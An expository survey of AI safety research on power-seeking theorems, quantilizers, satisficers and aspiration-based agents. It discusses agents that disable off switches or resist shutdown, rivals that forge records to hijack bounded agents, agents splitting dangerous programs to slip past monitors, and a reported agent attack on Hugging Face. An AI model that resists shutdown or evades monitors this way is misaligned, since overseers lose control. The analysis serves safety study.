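The direction of the tendency also depends on what the goals are about. At the start of the game the agent has five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If rewards are assigned to the first action itself, most assignments favour one of the other four. If climbing down were the only way to survive, most goals about actions would therefore lead to death, while most goals about later states would lead the agent down the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, though less useful in practice.

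### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

The count becomes a probability only if every arrangement of utilities is equally likely, and designers don't assign utilities at random. If 90% of the time they chose one of the two goals that rank death highest, the maximiser would die at least 90% of the time and the theorem would still be true. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not proved that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world. They note that seeking power would be harmless in an agent whose goals matched human interests, such as a mapmaking robot that protects itself from deactivation because people want it to.

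However, designers may not get the goals they choose because, as Turner and Tadepalli point out, an agent trained on a reward doesn't necessarily pursue it. The count would be a fair guide to the result if training scattered an agent's utilities widely and without pattern, but the theorem gives no evidence that training does this. Learning to value a cherry slightly too much is a more ordinary kind of error than swapping the value of a cherry with that of death.

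In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad calls the count "motivationally inert", arguing that an agent acts on the utilities it has and not on permutations of them. A defender could answer that an agent willing to shut down is lucky, since it might easily have had other utilities. Thorstad doubts that the permutations show even this. He is criticising the 2021 paper, but he expects many of his points to apply to the later theorems.

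Thorstad also describes an environment in which the same counting argument leads to a harmless result. In the original example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or a single state of permanent shutdown, and most goals favour the rooms because they offer more options. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to keep agents out of trouble. A sophisticated agent might instead see counting sheep in a thousand different states as much the same as shutdown, and value all those states alike. But then the number of states is little guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too.

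Thorstad's other main criticism is that keeping options open is very different from taking control of humanity. He observes that most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly any seek total control over everyone else, partly because they also care about other things. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also found that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But Gallow argued that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with. Pac-Man's avoidance of a ghost is therefore weak evidence that an AI system would try to take over the world, whether or not it is a maximiser.

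### Uniform and trusted base distributions

The proposition about quantilizers has a further weakness, because Taylor's design draws on what trusted people would do, not on a uniform distribution. In Dreamland, shutdown has a third of the base probability if it is one of three equally likely outcomes. Splitting it into eight harmless variants, with all outcomes still equally likely, raises its share to eight-tenths. In a distribution based on people's behaviour, the same split would divide the probability of shutdown among the variants without changing the total.

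Suppose an operator tells an office robot to stop. The robot can stop, carry on filing or carry on cleaning. People in the same position stop 98% of the time and choose each of the other options 1% of the time. The robot again assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and the table shows how often it stops.

| Utility of stopping | Number of goals | Uniform base, q = 0.1 | Trusted base, q = 0.1 | Trusted base, q = 0.01 |
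|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 80% | 0% |

With a uniform base distribution, the quantilizer behaves like a maximiser and disobeys under four of the six goals. With the trusted base distribution and q at 0.1, it is more likely to stop than to carry on under every goal, including those in which stopping is worthless. The proposition therefore can't be extended to all base distributions. But when q falls to 0.01, the quantilizer again disobeys under four of the six goals, as the proposition predicts, because the best-scoring 1% of ordinary behaviour is then all disobedience whenever stopping isn't the best outcome.

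The trusted distribution will include some power-seeking, since people seek promotion and try to keep their jobs. A quantilizer might do the same, up to 1/q times as often. Ordinary people try to seize control of a country much more rarely, so a quantilizer will also rarely try unless q is extremely small. Weighting outcomes by their probability under the trusted distribution reflects what designers fear better than weighting them all equally.

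The objection is still partly right, because stopping short of the maximum doesn't by itself give an agent any reason to accept shutdown. If 900 of a satisficer's 1,000 acceptable plans require it to keep running and it picks one at random, it keeps running 90% of the time. Lowering the aspiration level helps only if a larger share of the acceptable plans then allow shutdown. Any protection must come from something else, such as the base distribution, the order in which the agent searches, or an explicit rule about which acceptable plans are safer.

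### Aiming at a target

SatisfIA, Jobst Heitzig's project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, relies on explicit rules. Heitzig accepts that Turner's argument applies to plain satisficers and quantilizers, and he worries that unsafe ways of reaching a goal may be too common for a random choice to avoid. In the simplest of his group's aspiration-based designs, the agent aims for a particular expected value, so overshooting is also a failure. The group points out that usually only one policy or a few equivalent ones maximise a given objective, while a great many can hit a moderate target. The agent can then choose among these based on safety.

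The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. The agent works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals that each action leaves possible.
2. It gives each action a target of its own. This is the overall target if it lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the overall target and another whose target is no lower. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the overall target.
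4. Once it sees the result of its action, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the range that is now possible, and repeats the process.

In one of the group's examples, a household robot can stay at home, walk to a market or take a bus there. The bus has a two-in-three chance of arriving before the market closes. At the market, the robot can buy one or two packs of three apples each. Suppose its target is an average of 2.5 apples.

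| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Action's own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |

If the robot's two candidates are staying and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys one pack, for an average of 2.5 apples. If they are staying and taking the bus, it always takes the bus, because the bus's target already matches the robot's own. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the robot's new target at the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. It reaches the market two times in three, so the average is again 2.5.

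The algorithm always achieves the target on average if the agent's model of the world is correct and the target was possible at the start. Step 3 mixes two actions to give the right average, and step 4 preserves it because the agent keeps the same relative position in every state it might reach.

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 2.5 could walk to the market and buy six apples every time. The target rules this out but, like Armstrong's range, still allows gambles between extremes. SatisfIA's example is an agent that has to restore Earth's pre-industrial temperature and does so only on average, by gambling between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm can avoid such gambles by choosing moderate actions at each step, but only if moderate actions are available and something makes the agent choose them.

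*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures at once. The designer specifies a set of acceptable combinations, such as ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each, in any mix of apples and oranges. The agent first picks a candidate from all its actions, by any criterion its designers choose. It then picks other actions that can move the expected totals back towards the acceptable set, and gives the first candidate as much probability as the target allows.

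Dima and colleagues prove that this method works whenever the target is possible, in a finite Markov decision process that never returns to an earlier state. Planning time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, so the method is much faster than comparing whole policies. They have no proof of how quickly it finds a set of reference policies that surround the target, but their experiments in randomly generated environments suggest that the number of searches grows only in proportion to the number of measures.

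The measures can also be probabilities of events. A designer could require an agent to finish its task with probability at least 0.9 and to disable its off switch with probability at most 0.001. The second requirement directly limits one kind of power-seeking but, unlike Taylor's limit, it covers only events that the designer has thought of and that the agent's model can recognise.

### Choosing among the remaining policies

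Turner and Tadepalli's result applies to every procedure that depends only on expected utilities, so it doesn't cover an aspiration-based agent that also considers other features of its options. This doesn't prove that the agent is safe, and any advantage it has over a random satisficer depends on which features its designers choose.

Among other things, Dima and colleagues propose disordering potential, a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. It uses Shannon entropy, which is higher when more futures are possible and they are closer to equally likely. In a world without chance, a state's disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of different courses the agent could take from there. A room that leaves two courses open has a potential of 1 bit, and one that leaves eight open has 3 bits.

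An agent that prefers a low disordering potential avoids the options that, according to the counting argument, most agents would choose. In Pac-Man, going left leaves one possible future and going right leaves two, whatever the utilities are. If both directions are compatible with the agent's target, it would prefer to go left, even though most goals favour going right. An office robot with the same preference would favour stopping over staying active with many options.

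Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely, rather than simply minimise such a measure, which might itself be wrong in some way that nobody has noticed. An action's probability is proportional to e^(−βg), where g is its score on the safety measure and β determines how strongly safety counts. With entropy measured in natural units, Pac-Man would go left two times out of three if β were 1 and eight times out of nine if β were 3. A higher β gives more protection if the measure is right and less if it is wrong, much as a smaller q makes a quantilizer rely more on its proxy.

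SatisfIA's simpler safety measures can lead to the extreme actions they were intended to prevent, because they cover only one step at a time. Suppose an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. One measure penalises targets close to the limits of what is still possible, and an agent that minimises it harvests six apples on each of the first two days. Another penalises large changes on any one day, and an agent that minimises it harvests nothing for four days and then has to harvest six on each of the last two. The group therefore now prefers measures that take later actions into account, such as disordering potential.

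Those measures require a model of the world that can predict the consequences of many possible actions. The group also assumes that programmers write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the world model. This excludes any single neural network that learns both to predict and to act, and therefore most current AI agents built on language models. The group reports only preliminary experiments in which an agent learns the necessary values instead of calculating them from a known model. It also leaves open how to stop an agent from getting others to maximise on its behalf.

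### Modest goals that conflict with people

A critic of the project objected that the danger comes from conflicting goals rather than maximisation. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips could still end up in deadly conflict with humanity. People who learned of its plan would shut it down, so the surest way to get the paperclips might be to remove their ability to interfere.

Whether a bounded agent seeks power depends on how its designers express the goal. Suppose an agent's target is nine paperclips and there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off before it has made any. A capped satisficer, which gives no value to paperclips beyond the ninth, gains by removing the off switch because this raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%. An agent that aims for an expected total of nine can leave the switch alone and plan to make ten, since a 90% chance of making ten paperclips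 gives an expected total of nine.

This works only if the target is low enough to reach on average despite the risk of shutdown. If the agent can make at most nine paperclips, it can average nine only by removing every risk of shutdown. A preference for reliable results also gives the agent a reason to prevent shutdown. An agent that accepts the risk ends up with either ten paperclips or none, while one that disables its switch always has nine. Dima and colleagues suggest low variance as a criterion of good performance, which here would favour disabling the switch. Designers would have to give more weight to a safety measure that detected the danger.

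Making a few trillion paperclips might also take resources that people need, even if nobody tried to stop the agent. The project's researchers replied that conflicting goals are a severe problem, and that aspiration-based design may be a necessary part of safety but is not a complete solution. In their view, an AI system's goals come, directly or indirectly, from the tasks people give it, so a conflict between the system and humanity is ultimately a conflict between people. They argued that the system should therefore refuse a task that would probably interfere with what others want, as the order for paperclips would. For the most powerful systems, they suggested that a human jury might have to approve each plan before the system could carry it out. They expected such a jury to reject almost every goal of maximising something, so agents would be left with targets to meet and would need safe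 ways to meet them.

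## Whether the limit on harm holds when other agents act against it

Taylor's limit caps a quantilizer's expected harm at 1/q times that of its base distribution γ. The limit depends on γ and the cost c of each action. The proxy utility U affects which actions the agent favours but does not appear in the limit. A maximiser in the same environment could change how actions score under U, how much harm they do, or the records designers use to estimate γ. Several agents together might also cause harm that none could cause alone.

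Nobody appears to have published a theorem about quantilizers that face maximisers. The results below come from applying Taylor's inequality to invented examples. They show the most harm the limit permits but don't predict how often real rivals would cause it.

### Adversarial Goodhart

Adversarial Goodhart is the existing theory closest to this problem. In one model by Manheim and Garrabrant, an agent exploits the measure that a regulator uses to score states. The regulator is a threshold satisficer because it accepts every state that scores at least a set amount. Its measure equals its goal plus an error, and the agent favours states that have a high error and also serve the agent's own goal.

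Suppose a program buys headphones by their ratings. Half the models are good (+1) and half are bad (−1). Reviewers overrate half of them by 1 and underrate the other half by 1, so ratings run from −2 to 2. One company makes half the models and hides spyware in every one it makes. At first, reviewers overrate its models no more often than anyone else's. The company then buys good reviews for its own models and bad reviews for its competitors', so all of its models are overrated and all of its competitors' models are underrated.

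| How the program chooses | Chance of spyware before | Chance of spyware after |
|---|---|---|
| At random (q = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 50% | 100% |
| Satisficer, random choice among ratings of 0 or more | 50% | 67% |
| Satisficer, random choice among ratings of 2 | 50% | 100% |

A shopper who ignores ratings is no more likely to buy spyware than before. The false reviews affect only programs that select by rating, and they affect the most selective programs most. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this effect as a correlation between the agent's measure and its goal. The correlation is zero over all states and positive among the states that the regulator accepts. (It is zero over all states only if the error averages zero, a condition their general formula omits.)

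The adversary could be a separate company, but an agent could also find one through its own search. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a large enough space of plans will contain some that implement adversarial strategies. They add that weak optimisation seldom reveals this problem, partly because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term "adversarial" for a trained model that manipulates its own reward model.

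The forum post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* calls the adversarial part of the classification incomplete and too focused on one regulator facing one agent. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends it to groups of agents, including groups whose members mean each other no harm.

### A rival that changes only the scores

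Suppose human investors choose a certain fraudulent fund in one decision out of 1,000, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws at random from the top-scoring 1% of their choices. The fund normally scores too badly to be in that 1%, so the quantilizer never picks it. Then a rival that profits from the fund forges the fund's results and makes it the top-scoring option. The fund now makes up a tenth of the top 1%, so the quantilizer picks it with probability 0.1.

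This figure is already 1/q times the human rate, so further forgery cannot raise it. The rival gains nothing by learning q, the base distribution or the exact ranking method, because Taylor's proof covers the worst possible ranking. A maximiser that trusted the same forged results would go from never choosing the fund to always choosing it.

The rival can still make an agent that has never caused harm perform as badly as the limit allows. Designers should therefore switch the quantilizer on only if they could tolerate it choosing the fund one time in ten, even if they had watched it for a year without seeing it do so. If q were 0.001 or lower, the ceiling on that rate would be 1, and the quantilizer would have no more protection than the maximiser.

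### A rival that reacts to the agent's action

The harm from an action can include what other agents do in response. Suppose people sell a large block of shares in 2% of their decisions, and nothing else they do is harmful. Each sale does $5 of damage directly and another $95 by leading a rival's trading program to sell its own shares. Ordinary behaviour then causes an average of $2 of harm per decision, and a quantilizer with q at 0.1 causes an average of at most $20. The limit holds because the rival's reaction is counted as a consequence of the sale. Designers who counted only the direct damage would have put the average for ordinary behaviour at 10 cents and expected no more than $1 from the quantilizer.

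If the rival reacts only when a machine sells, designers could make this mistake even with perfect records of human trading, because those records would not include the extra $95. The inequality would still hold for the actual harm from the quantilizer's actions, but nobody could calculate the right limit from what happened when people took the same actions.

A rival can also prolong the exchange by answering each sale with a new provocation. If the harm depends on the whole series, the factors for the separate decisions multiply. Sampling all the replies in advance as a single policy would avoid this multiplication, but designers would then need to know how people respond to a rival that keeps provoking them.

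### A rival that anticipates the agent's rule

The imaginary adversary in the game described earlier knows the agent's probabilities, but it cannot raise the average harm of ordinary behaviour above the limit k. A real maximiser can push the average above k by making ordinary actions more harmful before the agent chooses among them.

Suppose a tenth of human traders' decisions are purchases through a particular broker. Each purchase does $10 of hidden harm and other decisions do none, so the average harm is $1 per decision. If these purchases are also the top-scoring tenth, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always makes them and causes $10 of harm per decision, which is its limit. A rival works this out, buys the broker and sells its clients' personal data, which adds $390 of harm to every purchase. The average harm of the human traders' decisions rises from $1 to $40, and the quantilizer now causes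 $400 of harm per decision.

Taylor's theorem still holds, since $400 is ten times $40, but the designers approved the agent on the understanding that it would cause at most $10 of harm. No choice of q can restore that limit, because even an agent that imitated people exactly would cause $40 of harm. In Demski and Garrabrant's version of the rule, designers who will accept an expected error of r set the fraction at c/r, where c is the average error under the trusted distribution. If r is $10, the fraction is 0.1 when c is $1 and 0.5 when c is $5. When c is $40, the formula gives 4, but the fraction can't exceed 1.

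A rival can have the same effect by changing the situations the agent faces. Suppose office clerks obey a well-forged payment request one time in five, but receive one only once in 1,000 days. They lose money this way on one day in 5,000. The designers of a quantilizer with q at 0.1 might therefore expect it to lose money at most ten times as often, or on one day in 500. But if a maximiser sends it a forged request every day, the relevant base rate is one in five. Ten times that is more than 1, so the quantilizer could pay every day without breaking the limit.

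Random choice gives a quantilizer some protection if a rival can prepare for only one action. With 1,000 equally likely plans and q at 0.1, the agent picks at random from the top 100, so a trap set for one plan catches it at most 1% of the time. A rival that can predict a maximiser's choice catches it every time. The quantilizer loses this advantage if the rival can tamper with something that all the top plans rely on, such as the exchange where the agent trades.

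### Records that rivals have altered or made out of date

Designers usually estimate ordinary harm from records, and records made before the rivals arrived come from a safer environment. Suppose clerks used to pay any invoice under $100 without checking it, which did no harm while nobody sent false ones. Fraudsters then start sending thousands of them, and the clerks begin to check every invoice. An agent that quantilizes over the old records may still pay without checking. If no clerk now does so, no value of q limits the agent's harm to a multiple of the harm that present-day clerks do.

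More recent records may include some that rivals have written. Suppose a fraction ε of the records are forgeries that all show the same harmful action, and this action scores highest on the proxy. The quantilizer then takes it with a probability of at least ε/q, or every time if ε is at least q. A rival can therefore control the agent completely by forging a tenth of its records when q is 0.1, or one in 1,000 when q is 0.001. Lowering q makes the agent optimise more strongly, but also makes it easier to hijack. An agent that simply imitated the records would take the forged action only as often as it appeared in them.

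Very few forgeries can be enough. Carey's most selective pinball quantilizer learned from only about four games. His experiment had no adversary, but four forged games with the highest scores would have replaced them all.

Manheim distinguishes false evidence, such as fake reviews, from the hiding of true evidence, as when financial firms trade privately so others can't see what they do. Hiding evidence can make ordinary behaviour look safer than it is. If rivals conceal nine-tenths of the harm that people's trades cause, designers will measure an average harm of $1 when the true average is $10. They will then expect a quantilizer with q at 0.1 to cause at most $10 of harm, when the real limit is $100. If they choose q by the formula described earlier, they may also pick a smaller q because the measured harm is low.

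Designers could accept records only from people whose identity and conduct they have checked, or freeze a set of records from before the rivals arrived. Frozen records are harder to forge, but they become less accurate as people adapt to the rivals. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution is supposed to come from. Competition makes this harder to answer, because rivals have had the chance to influence the most relevant records.

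### Several quantilizers at once

In another of Manheim's models, several agents each adjust something the others can't see, and disaster follows if their combined effect passes a threshold. His example is groups that fish in different regions until the whole fish population collapses.

Suppose five fleets share a stock of fish that will collapse if all five fish heavily in the same season. Each human captain fishes heavily in one season out of ten, independently of the others, so the chance of a collapse in any given season is 1 in 100,000. If the owners replace the captains with quantilizers that have q = 0.1 and score heavy fishing highest, all five fleets fish heavily in the first season and the stock collapses.

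In general, the factors for N quantilizers that draw independently multiply, as they do for N decisions by one agent. Their joint expected harm is at most (1/q)^N times that of the people they replace, or 100,000 times for the five fleets. If each fleet does separate damage that adds up, the factor is only 1/q.

Every owner could truthfully report that its program fished heavily only ten times as often as a human captain. A single agent can avoid the problem by drawing all its decisions at once, but five competing owners would have to let one program draw for all of them. Each owner could instead choose a larger q, but how large it must be depends on how many other fleets use quantilizers, which the owner may not know.

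The factor can exceed (1/q)^N if the agents' choices are linked. Suppose all five fleets run copies of one program with the same random seed, the number that determines its random draws, so they always make the same choice. Even with q at 1, where each copy imitates a captain, all five fish heavily in one season out of ten, which is 10,000 times as often as five human captains all do. Different seeds would solve this problem, but copies of one model may still make similar errors when they receive the same information.

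Human behaviour may also be safer than you would predict from each person's actions alone, because people respond to one another. Suppose two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge. Each goes first half the time, and they never go together because each watches the other. Two agents that copied only how often each driver goes first would both drive onto the bridge in a quarter of their meetings. To prevent this, the base distribution has to include how people respond to what they see others doing.

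Agents can cause trouble by interacting even when none of them optimises hard. Manheim cites two pricing programs on Amazon that followed simple fixed rules and together raised the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. They count an agent as unsafe if it ever asks a computer to run a program from a dangerous class. In their proof, sender 1 sends the number 1 and stops. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets the number 1, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, but the two are unsafe together. Sender 2 and receiver 2 do the same with the number 2.

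So no list of approved agents can be such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on it. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are dangerous together, even though both are on the list.

Franco and Gershenson also show that two agents can split a dangerous program into parts that look harmless and run one part each. A monitor that sees only one agent will let that agent's part through, even if the monitor could recognise the complete program. A monitor that saw both agents could put the parts together, but the agents may belong to different companies with separate safety systems.

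These agents are not quantilizers, and the proofs are about whether a dangerous event is possible, not about expected harm, which is what Taylor's limit bounds. A quantilizer could still act as a receiver. For example, the agent that obeys forged payment requests may look safe until a maximiser starts sending them.

Franco and Gershenson compare their result with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had opened an unsanctioned message board, where around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Franco and Gershenson think the behaviour probably spread from agent to agent through these messages, like an infection. They infer this from reports of the incident and have not tested it.

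*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the same incident using a method for large populations, in which each agent responds to the population's overall behaviour. It proves that no agent attacks if all of them are certain that nobody will check their provenance. Within the model, this holds whatever the agents' abilities and motives, but how the guarantee weakens depends on the population. The paper acknowledges that its model does not reproduce the incident and that it has no measurement of what the agents believed, so the theorem is weak evidence about real systems. Taylor's limit also depends on other agents, because they can change the average harm of ordinary behaviour.

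### The same tests for a satisficer

A threshold satisficer has no comparable ceiling, because its choice does not depend on how often people take an action. If a rival forges the fraudulent fund's results so that they reach the aspiration level, a satisficer that examines the fund first will always choose it, even though people choose it only once in 1,000 decisions.

A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options does better, but the rival can list the same option many times. Suppose there are 100 acceptable honest funds and the rival lists its own fraudulent fund under 900 names. The satisficer then chooses the fraudulent fund 90% of the time. A quantilizer based on people's behaviour would be unaffected unless the extra names led more people to invest in that fund.

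A rival that anticipates the satisficer's rule only has to find out the order in which the satisficer searches its options. It can then set a trap on the first acceptable option, which the satisficer is certain to choose. If the rival reacts to what the satisficer does, designers can count the reaction as part of the harm, but they have no average harm for ordinary behaviour to multiply by 1/q. A capped satisficer is no safer, since it will always choose the fund if the forged results make the fund look like the option most certain to reach the cap.

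Unlike a quantilizer, a satisficer doesn't need a base distribution, so a rival can't control it by forging records of what people do. But designers may set the aspiration level from past results, and rivals can put that level out of reach of every honest plan, as with the trading satisficer.

Satisficers may also do better than quantilizers in a group. If light fishing brings in enough to meet each fleet's aspiration level, and the programs consider light fishing first, no fleet fishes heavily and the stock survives. But if a maximiser joins them and takes so many fish that light fishing no longer yields enough, the satisficers will look for another acceptable option and may all turn to heavy fishing.

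### Harm that other agents do

Taylor's limit compares what happens when a quantilizer chooses an action with what happens when the action is drawn at random from its base distribution. It therefore does not reduce harm that occurs in both cases. Suppose a maximiser will crash the market and cause $1 million of harm whatever the quantilizer does. Even if the quantilizer adds at most $10 to that harm, the public still loses at least $1 million.

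If designers add the crash to the harm of every action, the average harm of ordinary behaviour rises to just over $1 million, and the limit for a quantilizer with q at 0.1 rises to just over $10 million. That limit still holds, but it is much looser than necessary, because the quantilizer can add no more than $10 of harm. Designers get a more useful limit if they leave out any harm that would happen whichever action the agent took.

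Sometimes the quantilizer's choice does affect whether another agent succeeds. Suppose bank clerks overlook one attempted fraud in 100, and the proxy rewards speed, so that skipping a check scores highest. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 could overlook every fraud and still stay within its limit. The losses would be small if hardly anyone attempted fraud, but very large if a maximiser attempted it every day.

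The cap also applies to helpful actions. If people would rarely shut down a rival's trading system, a quantilizer may hardly ever do so, even when this is the only way to prevent a crash. A firm that replaces its maximiser with a quantilizer avoids the harm its maximiser would have done, but other firms' maximisers can still rig the market.

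## How bounded agents fare against maximisers in contests and games

The firm that gives up its maximiser may also earn less than its rivals. The size of the loss depends on how its environment rewards performance. When firms compete for a single contract, a firm with a slightly weaker plan can lose the whole contract. But in some bargaining games, an agent that turns down low offers ends up with more than a maximiser does.

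### A contest against the best of 1,000 plans

Suppose two firms compete for a contract, and the firm with the stronger plan wins it. An ordinary plan is equally likely to have any strength between 0 and 1. One firm uses a quantilizer, which picks a plan at random from the top fraction q of ordinary plans, so its plan is equally likely to have any strength between 1 − q and 1. The rival firm's program draws 1,000 ordinary plans and uses the strongest, which makes it nearly a maximiser.

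A plan of strength x wins if all 1,000 of the rival's plans are weaker, which happens with probability x^1000. Averaging this over the quantilizer's range gives its chance of winning:

(1/q) ∫ x^1000 dx, from x = 1 − q to x = 1, which equals (1 − (1 − q)^1001) / (1001q).

| q | Chance of winning | Limit on expected harm, relative to ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 times |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10 times |
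| 0.01 | 10% | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 63% | 1,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 10,000 times |

An owner who wants to win more often has to accept a looser limit on harm. An even chance of winning requires a q of about 0.0016, which raises the limit to about 630 times the harm of ordinary behaviour. If the rival draws 10,000 plans instead of 1,000, the owner has to cut q by a factor of ten to keep the same chance.

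The owners of two competing quantilizers can push each other to lower q in the same way. If both have q at 0.1, each wins half the time. An owner who lowers q to 0.01 wins 95% of the time until the other owner does the same. Each then wins half the time again, but both limits on harm are ten times looser.

A threshold satisficer that examines plans in random order and stops at the first with a strength of at least 0.9 has the same 1% chance of beating the rival as the quantilizer with q at 0.1. If its owner instead defines "good enough" as an even chance of beating the rival, the plan needs a strength of at least 0.9993. The satisficer then has to examine about 1,440 plans on average to find one, which is more than the rival examines.

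These losses are so large because the losing firm gets nothing. If customers paid each firm in proportion to the strength of its plan, the quantilizer with q at 0.1 would earn 0.95 on average and the rival 0.999. The quantilizer's owner would earn about 5% less than the rival in exchange for a much tighter limit on harm.

### When refusing a gain pays

Two agents have $10 to split. The proposer suggests a division, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that maximises its payoff accepts one cent, so a proposer who knows this offers one cent. If the proposer instead knows that the responder will refuse anything below $3, it offers $3, since keeping $7 is better than keeping nothing. It has no reason to offer more, though it might have proposed an equal split if it had not known the threshold.

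A maximiser could announce the same threshold, but it would have no reason to refuse a low offer once it arrived. Some satisficers cannot make the threat credible either. A threshold satisficer with an aspiration level of $3 has no acceptable option when offered $2, so its designers have to add a rule that it refuses. A capped satisficer never refuses, because even a cent brings it closer to its cap, so it does no better than the maximiser.

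A quantilizer can inherit some bargaining power from people. Suppose a proposer dividing $10 can offer only $1 or $3, and people accept $1 half the time and $3 always. Offering a person $1 earns the proposer $4.50 on average, so it offers $3 and keeps $7. A quantilizer with q at 0.8 accepts $1 with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Offering it $1 earns the proposer about $5.63 on average, so the proposer still offers $3. But a quantilizer with q at 0.5 always accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1, and the quantilizer's owner gets $2 less than with q at 0.8.

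A higher threshold earns more as long as the other side gives way. If the proposer insists on keeping at least $5 and the responder insists on getting at least $6, they both get nothing. *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) studies how two satisficers resolve such conflicts when they bargain repeatedly. In its game, a high offer gives each player 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts it, and gives both players nothing if the responder rejects it. Standard game theory, which assumes that both players maximise their payoffs, predicts that the proposer will make the low offer and the responder will accept it.

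Napel's players repeat an action if its last payoff reached their aspiration level, and otherwise may switch. Each player's aspiration level moves part of the way towards every new payoff and occasionally shifts at random. In a simulation of 20 million rounds, the players split equally about 62% of the time, split unequally about 37% of the time, and failed to agree 1.5% of the time. The responder therefore averaged a payoff of about 1.6, compared with 1 under the standard prediction.

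Players did better when they were slow to lower their aspirations and slow to change course after a large disappointment. When both players were slow to change course, they disagreed more often and earned less in total.

Both players in the simulation were satisficers. A maximising proposer could exploit the responder's rule by making the low offer every time. The responder's aspiration level moves a fifth of the way towards each payoff, so four refusals in a row lower it from 2 to about 0.8. An offer of 1 then satisfies the responder, and it keeps accepting until a random shift raises its aspirations. Napel recognised that people might learn to exploit machines that play by this rule.

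### How satisficers come to cooperate

Napel took the rule from *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998), which applied it to games including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always gets a player more in a single round, so two maximisers who play once both defect and get 1 each. Karandikar and colleagues proved that two satisficers eventually cooperate most of the time if their aspirations adjust slowly enough and rarely shift at random.

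Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, explain why cooperation can survive a defection in a closely related model. With the payoffs above, it works like this:

1. Both players cooperate and have aspiration levels close to 3.
2. One player tries defecting and gets 5. This satisfies it, so it becomes more likely to defect again.
3. The other player gets 0. This disappoints it, so it also becomes more likely to defect.
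4. Once both defect, each gets 1. Both are now disappointed, and both become more likely to return to cooperation.

Neither player plans ahead or needs to know the other's payoffs, although the second player's defection looks like deliberate punishment. The process depends on the same two players meeting repeatedly. If each round paired players at random from a large population, a defector would usually have moved on before its victim reacted, and defecting would keep its advantage. But random pairing does not always favour maximisers. Dziubinski and Roy (2007) found that a population playing a coordination game can reach a stable state in which the payoff-maximising rule has died out and everyone coordinates efficiently.

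Low aspirations can also trap satisficers in a poor outcome. If both players of the prisoner's dilemma would be content with a payoff of 1, mutual defection satisfies them and neither has a reason to try anything else. *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) finds that the stable outcomes are either efficient, meaning that neither player could gain without the other losing, or a particular kind of equilibrium that may be inefficient. The players' initial aspirations help determine which they reach.

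None of these theorems covers a satisficer that faces a maximiser. One example is a satisficer that has a fixed aspiration level of 2 and switches moves whenever it gets less than that, a rule game theorists call win-stay-lose-shift. Against an opponent that always defects, it alternates between cooperating for 0 and defecting for 1, an average of 0.5. The opponent alternates between 5 and 1, an average of 3, which is no more than it would get from steady cooperation. With these payoffs, the opponent gains nothing by exploiting the satisficer. If a lone defector got 6 instead of 5, the opponent would average 3.5 and would gain from exploitation.

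An adjustable aspiration level limits the damage. After enough bad rounds the level falls to 1 or below, and the satisficer defects every time. Both players then get 1 per round, which gives an opponent that looks ahead a reason to cooperate. In Napel's bargaining game the same flexibility worked against the responder, because lower aspirations made it accept worse offers.

### A comparison of 25 algorithms

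In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tested how well satisficing does against a wide range of partners. They compared 25 algorithms in repeated games with two players and two actions each, using 144 game structures. The games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. At each length, they ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst-case performance, and success in elimination tournaments and a simulated evolving population.

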